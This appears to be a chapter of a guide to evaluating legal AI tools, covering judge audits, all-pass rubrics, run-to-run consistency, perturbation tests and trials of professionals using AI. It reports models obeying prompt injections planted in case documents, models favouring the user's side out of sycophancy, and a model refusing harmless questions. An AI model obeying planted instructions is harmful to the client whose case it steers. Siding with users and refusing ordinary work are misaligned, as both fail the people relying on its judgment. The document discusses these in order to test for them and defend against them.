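Overall agreement between the judge and the experts can be misleading. If a system meets 96.3% of the criteria, a judge that passes everything will agree with the experts 96.3% of the time and never find an error. An audit should therefore measure wrongly passed and wrongly failed criteria separately. It also needs extra examples of failed criteria, because a random sample would contain few.

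For example, suppose a judge fails 266 of a system's 7,200 criteria and passes 6,934. Experts regrade 100 of the failures and 300 of the passes. They overturn 20 of the failures, and find that 3 of the passes should have been failures. Scaled up to all 7,200 criteria, the result is:

| | Experts: met | Experts: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 6,865 | 69 |
| Judge: fail | 53 | 213 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 98% of the criteria but misses an estimated 69 of the 282 real failures, or about a quarter. That estimate depends on just three errors in the sample. The true number could be anywhere from about 24 to 200, so the experts should check more of the passes.

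The audit should also cover several systems. *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark with rubrics that require professional knowledge, measures how far a judge's grades for each system differ from human ones:

bias = (1/N) × Σ (judge's grade − human grade)

Here N is the number of criteria, and a grade is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The bias index is the highest bias minus the lowest across three models. If a judge is 2 points too generous to one model and 3 points too harsh on another, the index is 5 points. A judge that is 2 points too generous to all three has an index of zero and can still rank them correctly.

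Sometimes a piece of work has no single correct grade. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluators usually combine several human ratings into one "gold" label, although the criterion may be ambiguous or the experts may disagree for good reasons. If three lawyers rate a risk as high and two as medium, a judge that rates it medium hasn't clearly made a mistake. One solution is to keep all five ratings and check whether the judge disagrees with the lawyers more often than they disagree with each other. If the lawyers are split on many criteria, evaluators should revise the rubric before treating the judge's disagreements as errors.

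Finally, experts should grade some complete documents, because a judge that makes few errors on individual criteria can still be wrong about whether many documents pass all of them. The experts will have to repeat at least part of the audit when the judge changes. Artificial Analysis, for example, used one judge in July and uses three different ones in its current version.

### Errors in the test

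The test itself can also contain errors. Before the November results, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could have satisfied from the private tasks, and replaced a source document that didn't match its task. The 17 were only about 0.2% of the 7,200 criteria, but if each was in a different task, 14% of the tasks were impossible to pass and even a perfect agent could have scored no more than 86%. If all 17 were in one task, the maximum score would still have been above 99%.

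Vals also found a fault in the grading software. Lawyers negotiate contracts with redlines, which show each side's edits as tracked changes in a Word file. The software dropped the tracked changes when it read these files, so the judges couldn't see what an agent had inserted or deleted, and an agent could have made the right edits and still failed. Anthropic fixed the same problem in its own software, along with another that lost the ends of very long outputs. It estimates that the two fixes together raised all-pass scores by 0.5 to 1 point.

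Anthropic had also excluded 16 public tasks with defective data. It identified them before testing, which matters because a developer that removes tasks as defective after testing can easily end up removing the ones its model failed.

A firm building its own test can look for these errors by listing the criteria that every system fails. A lawyer can then try to satisfy them using only the test's documents, to find out which are hard and which are faulty. Criteria that every system passes are also worth checking, since the judge scoring the work might be passing them whatever the system wrote.

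### Is all-pass grading too strict?

Grupen and colleagues defend all-pass grading with the example of a report that finds eight of a deal's ten risks. They argue that the report isn't 80% useful, because either missing risk could change the price or cause trouble after the deal closes. They also consider all-pass grading the best way to distinguish effective agents from those that aren't ready to work autonomously. The work of reviewing also supports their position, because a lawyer who doesn't know which three of 60 points are wrong may have to check all 60.

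But LAB uses all-pass grading, so missing any one criterion fails the task, whether it concerns formatting or a legal conclusion. A report with a badly formatted table fails just as one that omits a contract does, though a partner would react very differently to the two.

The all-pass rate also depends on how finely the rubric is divided. An agent with a 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion, independent of the others, has a 42% chance of passing a task with 23 criteria and less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing one with 194. Splitting one criterion into three can make a task harder to pass even if the agent has to do the same work.

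All-pass grading stops being informative on very large tasks. *Extending Legal Agent Bench to M&A Due Diligence* (Pereyra, 2026) describes a simulated company sale with more than 3,500 documents. Agents have to find dozens of issues, and the rubrics have hundreds of criteria. None of Harvey's baseline systems met more than 43.8% of the criteria on such tasks, so their all-pass rates would almost certainly all be zero. Harvey reports the criterion pass rate instead.

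It is also hard to know what score is good, because these leaderboards include no scores for lawyers. A competent associate might also miss some of the 57 change-of-control criteria, and partners expect to correct associates' drafts. An answer that is better than the expert's own may also lose marks under the expert's rubric, and the attorneys who reviewed CoCounsel's work for Thomson Reuters found many such answers.

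Artificial Analysis partly addresses this problem by also reporting how often a system misses at most one or two criteria. If a task has 60 criteria and errors are independent, an agent that meets 96.3% of criteria would miss none in 10% of tasks and at most two in 62%. The near-pass rate still doesn't show whether the missed criteria were important.

A firm could instead have its partners mark the criteria that a report must meet before they would send it to a client, and require the agent to meet all of those. If they marked 15 of 60 criteria, an agent with independent errors and a 96.3% pass rate would meet all 15 in 57% of reports. The firm could count the other errors to measure how much editing the report needs. All-pass grading of the important criteria, combined with a hallucination check, seems about right if nobody will review the report, but it's too strict for a first draft that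 a lawyer will rewrite anyway.

Harvey has a commercial interest in how people answer these questions. LawSites notes that the benchmark comes from a dominant vendor, whose team chose the tasks and decided what good legal work looks like. Harvey has since trained its own model, Tenet, on tasks with the same structure as LAB's. Harvey reports that Tenet completes almost twice as many private LAB tasks as the model it started from. Tenet also did better than that model on other companies' tests, so it probably learned more than how to satisfy Harvey's rubrics. Still, a buyer comparing Harvey with a competitor should want results from a test that neither company designed.

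### A similar test in medicine and finance

GDP.pdf, a 2026 test from the data company Surge AI, applies the same kind of grading across ten fields, including healthcare, finance and insurance. It has 100 prompts with real professional documents. A system might have to interpret a dosage table that runs over several pages or reconcile figures from several quarterly filings.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 met 85.5% of the criteria when it could use tools, but did not give the strict pass rate. According to *System Card*, a Hacker News post about two earlier Claude models, Claude Mythos 5 met 87.6% of the criteria with tools, while Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model, fully passed only 29.8% of the tasks. The two set-ups weren't identical, but the gap between the two measures is similar to the one on LAB.

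The results also depended on Anthropic's software and its choice of judge. The software had been cutting off documents longer than 100 pages, and fixing this raised the scores significantly. Anthropic replaced Surge's judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with its own Claude Opus 4.7, so a Claude model was grading other Claude models. Before using such a system to read dosage tables, a hospital would need its own clinicians to check the grades and find out whether the missing 14.5% included any doses.

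## Repeated and altered test cases

A system that reads a dosage table correctly today may misread it tomorrow, or misread a scanned copy of it. A test that runs each task once, as Legal Research Bench does, can't reveal either problem. Testers look for these problems by running the same case several times, or by changing one thing in the case and checking whether the answer changes when it should and stays the same otherwise.

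### Running the same question several times

If a system has a probability p of answering a question correctly, and its runs are independent, the chance that it is right on all k runs is:

P(all k right) = p^k

If each run has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all five runs are right is 0.9^5, or 59%. The chance that at least one is right is 99.999%. A presenter who can retry until a good answer appears benefits from the higher figure. But if five lawyers ask the same question for five clients, they all need the right answer, and the chance of that is 59%.

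In practice, repeated runs on the same question aren't independent. Suppose Systems A and B each average 90% on 100 questions, and each question is run five times. System A has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly in each run, so it gets about 59 questions right all five times. System B always gets the same 90 right and the same 10 wrong, so it gets 90 right all five times. Most systems fall somewhere in between, because some causes of error persist across runs. For example, if the search keeps fetching an overruled case, the answer will probably be wrong every time.

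Testers therefore need to measure consistency directly. If a system gets c of n runs right on a question, the estimated chance that k runs would all be right is:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If five of six runs are right, the estimate for four runs is 5/15, or 33%. Averaging these estimates over all questions gives a rate for the system.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied this formula to 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions formed 136 groups of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and 94% to 98% when four runs of the same question all had to be right. When all four variants had to be right on all four runs, the five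 models averaged 86%.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and 97.5% correctly on all four runs. If its errors had been independent across runs, the second figure would have been 91.5%, so nearly all its errors were on questions it got wrong every time. It got 92.4% of whole groups right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind on a single try but 29.4 points behind on whole groups, partly because it refused some harmless questions.

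These figures show that passing one version of a question is weak evidence that a model will pass the next. Among the twelve best models, in most groups with any failure, the model answered three of the four variants correctly on all six runs. The figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

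One remedy is to ask five times and take the majority answer. If the runs are independent and each is 90% reliable, the majority is right 99% of the time. Voting doesn't help with questions that the system always gets wrong, which accounted for about half of the shortfall on whole groups across the 18 models.

### How unstable legal answers are

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested consistency on 500 questions drawn from US federal appeals in which one of the three judges had dissented. Each question summarised the facts and both sides' best arguments, then asked which party should win. The researchers put every question to each of three models 20 times. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks words, to zero.

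A model counted as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers favoured a different party from the rest. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, possibly because small rounding differences between a provider's servers can change the output.

These figures depend partly on the number of runs. If a model gives its less common answer 5% of the time, 20 runs have a 64% chance of revealing it, but five runs have only a 23% chance. The models are old, and the questions were hard enough that judges disagreed on them, so current tools are probably much more stable on routine questions.

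AI agents can vary in their actions as well as their conclusions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times each on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and two years of new releases had improved overall reliability only slightly. Agents tended to choose similar actions on each run but take them in a different order, which would make a legal agent's work harder to audit.

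Average scores can hide this instability. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), only 79% of single test runs gave the same verdict in all three repetitions, yet the models' overall scores hardly changed. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that 21.2% of individual outcomes changed when researchers reran an unchanged comparison of two closely matched models. If a new product version fails ten cases that the old one passed, a firm should therefore rerun those cases on both versions before blaming the update.

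When a repeated test gives different results, the model judge may be the cause. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that setting the temperature to zero cut one judge's rate of reversed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8%, but another's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. Grading one saved answer several times shows how much of the variation comes from the judge.

If the housing practice ran all 300 questions five times, it would have 1,500 answers, which would take 250 hours to grade. It could instead run only 50 questions five times, including the lockouts, and grade the answers in about 42 hours, or less if many are the same. The repeats would measure consistency, but the 250 answers would still cover only 50 cases.

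### Changing one thing at a time

A system's advice should normally stay the same when a tester rewords the question, reorders the documents or changes a party's name, but it should often change when the tester alters the jurisdiction, a date or a decisive fact. A good test includes both kinds of change, because a system that always gives the same answer would pass every case in which the answer should stay the same.

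The Veterans Affairs example is a convenient test case. The losing party had 60 days to appeal a judgment of 1 May 2026, so the deadline was 30 June.

| Change to the question | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The Department's lawyer asks how long the other side has | Still 30 June |
| The court entered judgment on 15 May | 14 July |
| The opponent was a private company | 1 June, because the limit is 30 days and the last day is a Sunday |
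| The user says the 60 days run from 8 May, when the judgment arrived by post | The system corrects the user and still says 30 June |

A system that always counted 60 days from the judgment would get the original question and three of the variants right, and only the variant with the private company would reveal the error. A system that accepted the false premise in the last variant would give a deadline of 7 July, a week too late.

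The housing practice could also change the state in an eviction question to a neighbouring one. The assistant should then apply that state's notice period or decline because the question is outside its approved use. It fails if it repeats the original answer and citations.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested both kinds of change on small open models. Rewording a human rights question without changing the facts or the legal authority changed the verdict in 13.8% to 23.3% of cases, depending on the model. Replacing the authority changed it in 31.0% to 58.6%. Because rewording alone changed so many verdicts, some of the changes seen after replacing the authority probably had nothing to do with the law. Testers should also rerun the unaltered question to see how often the verdict changes anyway.

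Rewording a question can also shift a model's answers systematically. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked models whether the ordinary meaning of a term covered a given situation. Adding a negation to the question changed a Llama model's share of "covered" answers by 44 percentage points. Repeated runs might not reveal this kind of error, because a model can give the same wrong answer to the negated question every time. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) similarly found that a model judge can become more stable across repeated calls while becoming less stable across rewordings, or the reverse.

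Names matter when they suggest a person's race or gender. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 65 yes-or-no questions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied only the stated race and gender. Stating these details changed GPT-4.1's odds of saying yes by a factor of about 47 on average, compared with a version that mentioned neither. A shift that large doesn't necessarily change the answer, since odds that fall from 10,000 to 1 to about 200 to 1 still produce a yes. Telling the model to ignore race and gender moved its answers further from the ones it gave without the information. Removing those details before asking is safer.

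*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) reports that accuracy on medical questions fell from 65.2% to 50.5% as researchers added more misleading material that looked authoritative. Accuracy on questions of EU law fell from 35.7% to 14.8%. A hospital could run a similar test by putting a withdrawn guideline among the documents its system searches.

### Agreement with the user's side

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user regardless of the merits. Christian and Mazor tested for it with 60 disputes, including quarrels over loans, inheritance and child custody. Every prompt contained both parties' full accounts, and only the order and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, favoured the user's side in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 also favoured the user's side on average, but in some disputes it favoured the other party. Telling it not to be sycophantic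 made it biased against the user.

Both models are now old, but the test is easy to repeat. A lawyer can label the parties D and Q and ask which has the better case, without saying which one is the client.

Legal work complicates the test because lawyers often have to take a side. A draft argument for the landlord should differ from one for the tenant. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) identifies the risk as what a one-sided text leaves out. So the firm should request an assessment of the case from each side, and check that each side's chances of success and the list of authorities against it stay the same in both versions.

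Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* proposes a test in which two users ask a system to assess the same lawyer's letter about a signed settlement, and one of them hints that she hopes the letter is wrong. The hint shouldn't affect the assessment. The tester then changes a fact that should matter, such as whether anyone signed the release. A system also fails the test if it disagrees with users by default.

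The problem also appears in longer consultations. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turned 461 Chinese and US court cases into interviews with a simulated client, who described events as the real party had believed they happened. Each model could ask questions for up to ten turns and then wrote a memo, which model judges compared with the court's findings. The best of 26 models, GPT-5.5, scored only 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning.

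In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a memo that covered 95% of the facts and contained no unsupported claims. But it did not check whether the bonus had any basis in a contract or policy before accepting the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages. It resolved none of the legal issues on the experts' list, and a check for hallucinations would have missed the problem.

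Zhang and colleagues replayed every case with clients who were cooperative, dependent, withdrawn or adversarial, keeping the underlying facts the same. Models did worse with dependent and withdrawn clients than with cooperative ones. Adversarial clients reduced performance less. A firm that tests an intake tool only with articulate, helpful volunteers will probably overestimate how well it works.

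### Poor scans, long files and planted instructions

Kelly and colleagues provide indirect evidence about how well models read scanned pages. The nine best models in their study got 83% to 97% of text-only groups completely right, but only 64% to 89% of groups with images. More reasoning barely helped with visual tasks. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high improved its score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following groups, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision groups. Many of the images were AI-generated pictures, so a firm still has to test its own paperwork. It can print and scan documents from its existing test cases, then compare results on the scans with results on the clean files. The correct answers stay the same, so a consistent drop across repeated runs would suggest that scanning is the cause.

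The firm can make a similar comparison for length. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that one of their three models gave slightly less stable answers to longer questions, but their longest question had 963 words, and a litigation file may have thousands of pages. The firm can test the system on the relevant documents alone, then add several hundred irrelevant ones and move the decisive page from the beginning to the middle and then to the end.

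If an attachment is missing, the system should name it and explain which conclusions depend on it. Models don't always do this. In one of Zhang and colleagues' interviews, a withdrawn client gave evasive answers about whether a photo identified someone and where an online report had come from. Kimi K2.6 treated the photo as identifying someone and the report as fabricated, although the client had established neither. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), a simulated judge kept deciding cases after researchers removed the relevant statutes or the established facts, but its judgments became less stable. A firm can test for this by deleting an attachment that determines the answer and failing any response that guesses the missing information.

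A document from the other side can also contain a prompt injection, which is text meant to steer an AI system that reads it. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, researchers inserted an instruction in the case facts telling the model which verdict to reach. Five small models followed the instruction in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases. Commercial products may have better defences, and a firm can check by placing a harmless instruction in a test document. The system should ignore it and preferably alert the lawyer. A random sample of old files can't show how often such attacks will succeed, because an opponent can choose a document that works. If the system follows a planted instruction even once in testing, the firm has a reason to keep it away from the other side's documents until the vendor has fixed the problem.

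### When variation is harmless

Some variation is unavoidable, and lawyers give different answers too. *Caveat Lector* (2024) argues that identical questions should get identical answers, but accepts that several answers may be viable when the law allows more than one approach. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert review pairs of answers that favoured opposite parties. The expert found no unsound legal analysis in any of them, and the answers differed because the models gave the arguments different weight.

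But a lawyer who asks once sees only one of those answers, and may not learn that the next would have favoured the other party. The housing practice's reference answers can require every answer to explain the disagreement. Twenty answers that did so could differ in wording and still give the client the same advice.

The firm can tell differences in wording from differences in advice by comparing the answers part by part. Stanford Law School suggests comparing the conclusion, confidence, authorities cited, treatment of unfavourable law and recommended action. A firm should also compare any deadlines or sums of money. In the appeal example, "60 days after judgment" and "by 30 June" are the same advice, but "by 1 June" is different advice. If two answers reach the same conclusion from different cases, a lawyer has to check whether both cases support it. For the remaining differences, the lawyer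 can ask whether the client would act differently depending on which answer they read.

Suppose the housing practice runs 50 questions five times each and gets the same advice every time on 40. On six others, the advice varies but every version is defensible, so the assistant should have told the lawyer that the law was uncertain. On the last four, at least one version is wrong, and the practice counts those questions as failures. It also has to check the 40 consistent answers against its reference answers, because a system can give the same wrong answer every time, such as a 30-day deadline for the Veterans Affairs appeal.

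How much inconsistency is acceptable depends on how the answer will be used. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for agents that act without human review, and suggest setting a minimum level of consistency for moving from a pilot to live use. The housing practice can tolerate some variation in research answers that a lawyer will read. If the assistant entered court deadlines straight into the calendar, two different dates for the same case would be enough reason to stop using it.

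## Trials with professionals using AI

A lawyer who reads an AI system's draft may fix its mistakes, overlook them or add new ones. The client gets the joint work of the lawyer and the tool, which can be much better or worse than the tool's own test score suggests.

In a medical trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians were randomly assigned to use either a language model and their usual resources or the usual resources alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the results for the 50 physicians, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so a hospital that had seen only the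 model's score would have expected a much larger benefit.

Later trials were more encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, physicians with GPT-4 did better on patient care tasks but took longer. In the other, from 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

These trials assigned the tool at random, which a firm's pilot rarely does. If a firm compares lawyers who chose to use a tool with lawyers who didn't, the users may be more motivated, more skilled or working on easier matters. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the tool.

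### Law students with and without AI

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI assistance with legal analysis. Law students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) then tested two newer kinds of tool in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. Vincent AI is a legal product that uses retrieval-augmented generation, and o1-preview was an OpenAI model designed to reason at length before answering. Clio, which now sells Vincent, puts the number of students in the published version at 137 in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, while reports on the 2025 preprint gave 127.

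The six tasks were typical of a junior lawyer's work: a client email, a legal memo, a non-disclosure agreement, a motion to consolidate, a letter about a non-compete clause and an analysis of a complaint. Each student did two tasks with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two without AI, so a strong writer raised the average in all three conditions. Three groups of students rotated through the conditions in different orders, according to *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (AEA RCT Registry, 2024). The graders didn't know which tool a student had used.

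The preprint's results, as reported by LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025), were:

| | Vincent AI | o1-preview | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality gain on the four tasks that improved | 8–15% | 10–28% | – |
| Time saved on five of the six tasks | 14–37% | 12–28% | – |
| Productivity gain | 38–115% | 34–140% | – |
| Cases of invented material | 3 | 11 | 4 |

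The published version gives productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five tasks. Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement.

The quality score was the average of five grades from 1 to 7, for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. The last three are mostly about presentation. If a memo gains a point on each of them and loses a point on accuracy, its average still rises by 0.4, a 10% gain if it started at 4. This matters because the evidence on accuracy was mixed. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that Vincent reduced accuracy on one task. With o1-preview, accuracy improved when students analysed a single document that the researchers supplied, and the legal analysis improved on three tasks.

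The productivity figures, which divide quality by minutes, also need care. A 28% gain in quality combined with a 28% saving in time would raise productivity by 78%, well short of 140%. One likely reason for the gap is that the researchers averaged each student's ratio, which gives a lot of weight to anyone who finishes very quickly. Suppose two students each score 4, one in 20 minutes and the other in 100. Their average productivity is 80% higher than that of two students who score 4 in 60 minutes each, although both pairs spent two hours in total. The time savings are more useful for planning a firm's workload, but they were self-reported.

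The counts of invented material are small. The 127 students each did two tasks per condition, or about 254 pieces of work, so even o1-preview's eleven cases amount to about 4%. If o1-preview had made no difference, a split as uneven as eleven cases with it and four without AI would still occur about 12% of the time. Vincent had only one fewer case than work without AI. The counts also cover only what the students submitted, so Vincent's lower count than o1-preview's could mean that it produced less invented material or that students caught more of it.

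The students thought o1-preview was better for speed and Vincent was better for quality, but o1-preview improved the quality of their work more.

Small differences in a product's design can also matter. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) had 206 law students examine legal complaints with AI highlighting, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, and the summary made no difference. Students with both were faster than those with neither but slower than those with highlighting alone. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which makes such tools.

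### Using AI early and using it late

Many lawyers worry that people who let AI do the reading will understand the law less well when they have to work without AI. Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, tested this with about 100 second- and third-year students at the University of Minnesota. The researchers preregistered their prediction that the worry would prove justified.

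The students worked on a problem about restrictions that stay attached to personal property when it is sold. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the four stages:

| Stage | Time limit | AI allowed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Write a memo combining five sources into one rule | 75 minutes | Half the students |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without notes | 10 minutes | Nobody |
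| Write a memo applying the rule to a client's case | 60 minutes | Nobody |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Everybody |

In the first stage, the AI group's work was 50% to 70% better than the others', according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The AI group averaged about 61 minutes, compared with about 70 for the others. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that 75 minutes was too short to absorb the material without AI. One of the researchers replied that the sources were only 12 pages long and that the team had tested the time limit beforehand.

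At the third stage, the students who had used AI earlier unexpectedly wrote better memos without it. In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz attributed this to a better grasp of the rules. The advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of each student's first memo.

But students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so the AI group may just have had better notes rather than a better understanding of the law. The closed-book questions are a better test of understanding, and the researchers report only that using AI did no harm on them. Good notes are enough for an associate writing at a desk, but they help less when a judge asks an unexpected question.

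At the last stage, students with weak memos tended to improve them, while those with strong memos often made them slightly worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted changes that made careful wording less precise. He says this is speculation, and the randomisation doesn't help test it because everybody revised with AI. Some of the pattern is probably due to luck in grading. If the same memos were graded again unchanged, the highest-scoring ones would tend to score lower and the lowest-scoring ones higher. A group that revised without AI would show how much of the decline was due to the tool.

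### Visible errors and missing material

Schwarcz's students may have accepted Gemini's edits because of automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, defines this as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them. Automation bias is one reason to measure what share of errors human reviewers catch instead of assuming that review works.

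Suppose 50 of every 1,000 outputs contain a serious error and reviewers catch 70% of them, so 15 reach the client. If a new version of the tool makes serious errors in only 20 of every 1,000 outputs, but reviewers come to trust it and catch just a quarter of them, 15 still reach the client.

The catch rate also depends on the kind of error. An error of commission is something wrong in the text, such as a misquoted statute or the wrong deadline. An error of omission is something the text should include but doesn't. Psychologists also use these terms for mistakes made by the person using the system. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes commission as following wrong advice and omission as failing to act because the system gave no prompt.

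To notice that a memo omits a case, a reviewer has to know the case already, have a checklist of points to cover, or run their own search. Reading the memo more carefully doesn't help, because nothing in the text shows that the case exists.

Suppose that 20 of the 50 serious errors are omissions. Reviewers catch 21 of the 30 visible errors, which is 70%, but only one of the omissions. That leaves 28 errors per 1,000 outputs instead of 15. If researchers had planted only visible errors in an experiment, they would still have measured a catch rate of 70%.

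### How physicians respond to wrong advice

Medical researchers have done experiments in which professionals are given wrong advice, sometimes deliberately. In an early one, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

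Training in how to use AI doesn't necessarily prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial, compared physicians who received erroneous recommendations from a language model with physicians who received error-free ones. The review for psychologists cites a randomised study of this kind that found significant automation bias among physicians using a state-of-the-art model.

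In another randomised trial, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made diagnoses both with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations, or 2.3%. Of these, 12 met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. The pathologists may not have caught all of the other 108, since they might have got some of those wrong without AI too. But the result suggests that wrong advice misled them far less often than it misled the radiologists.

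In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied what makes wrong advice persuasive to dermatologists. 46 physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing the answer and sources of a retrieval system called CORA. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

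The most useful cases for measuring reliance are those in which the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right:

| Situation | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

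When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer about two-thirds of the time. This rate is uncertain because it is based on only 23 decisions. The researchers also did not assign supportive sources at random. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support in its sources, which would produce the same pattern. Still, the result should concern lawyers, because legal research tools attach citations to almost everything, and misgrounded answers also cite real cases.

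These physicians had also committed to an answer before they saw CORA's. A lawyer who starts from the AI's draft has not, and might accept a wrong answer more often. Writing down the expected answer first, even in two lines, could therefore be an easy safeguard, and it might also expose some omissions.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that users defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, and that adding explanations does not consistently help. If lawyers behave the same way, they will be more likely to miss a misreading of a line of cases than a wrong party name. *The Promise and the Peril of the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Legg, McNamara and Alimardani, 2025) includes automation bias among the reasons lawyers misuse AI in litigation.

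### Does checking use up the time saved?

Thorough review takes time. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that because of this, AI will often have negligible net value for lawyers. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Generative AI is disconnected from reality, so it can't tell whether its statements are true, and users can't see how it reached them.
2. Lawyers have overriding duties of honesty and integrity, and must not mislead the court.
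3. As AI makes legal work more efficient, lawyers therefore need to verify correspondingly more by hand.
4. The net value of AI is the time it saves minus the cost of verifying its work, a test that Yuvaraj explains on Future Ready Lawyer's *The Verification-Value Paradox*.
5. That net value will often be negligible.

The duties are not in dispute, and neither is the fact that models make false statements, although a firm can measure how often a tool is wrong on a given task without seeing inside it. The weak point in Yuvaraj's argument is the word "correspondingly", because confirming that a case supports a sentence may take five minutes when finding the case would have taken an hour. The argument is strong for omissions, though, because checking for them can mean repeating the research.

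In the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, the time savings of 12% to 37% already accounted for whatever checking the students chose to do. The largest saving with o1-preview was 28%, or 28 minutes on a task that takes 100 minutes by hand. A practising lawyer who spent three more minutes than the students did checking each of ten authorities would lose that saving.

Bednar and colleagues told their AI group to read the sources and check Gemini's summary against them. The group still finished about nine minutes (roughly 12%) sooner and produced much better memos. This is good evidence against a strong version of the paradox, at least when the sources fit on 12 pages and nobody has to search for more. But a tool can also improve the work without saving time, as it did for the physicians who took longer with GPT-4.

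Yuvaraj's formula also doesn't count better work as a benefit or allow for the checking that is done without AI. Partners already check drafts by junior lawyers, so only the additional checking should count against AI. In the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, work done without AI contained four cases of invented material and would have needed checking too.

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), written from a practitioner's point of view, points out that Yuvaraj offers no new empirical evidence and that lawyers adopt AI for particular parts of a file. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) accepts the paradox but considers verification light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. Clio argues that linked citations let lawyers check a claim in seconds, which may be long enough to see that a case exists but not to read what it decided.

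The net saving is probably real for short drafting tasks based on documents the lawyer already has, but Yuvaraj may well be right about open-ended research in an unfamiliar field.

### From law students to a working practice

All these legal trials used students. Schwarcz considers them good proxies for first- and second-year associates. He told the American Arbitration Association that he would like to test practising lawyers but can't afford to pay 100 of them for three hours. He expects experienced lawyers to benefit more because they are better at judging the output. The mammography results partly support him, since the experts resisted wrong suggestions more often than beginners did.

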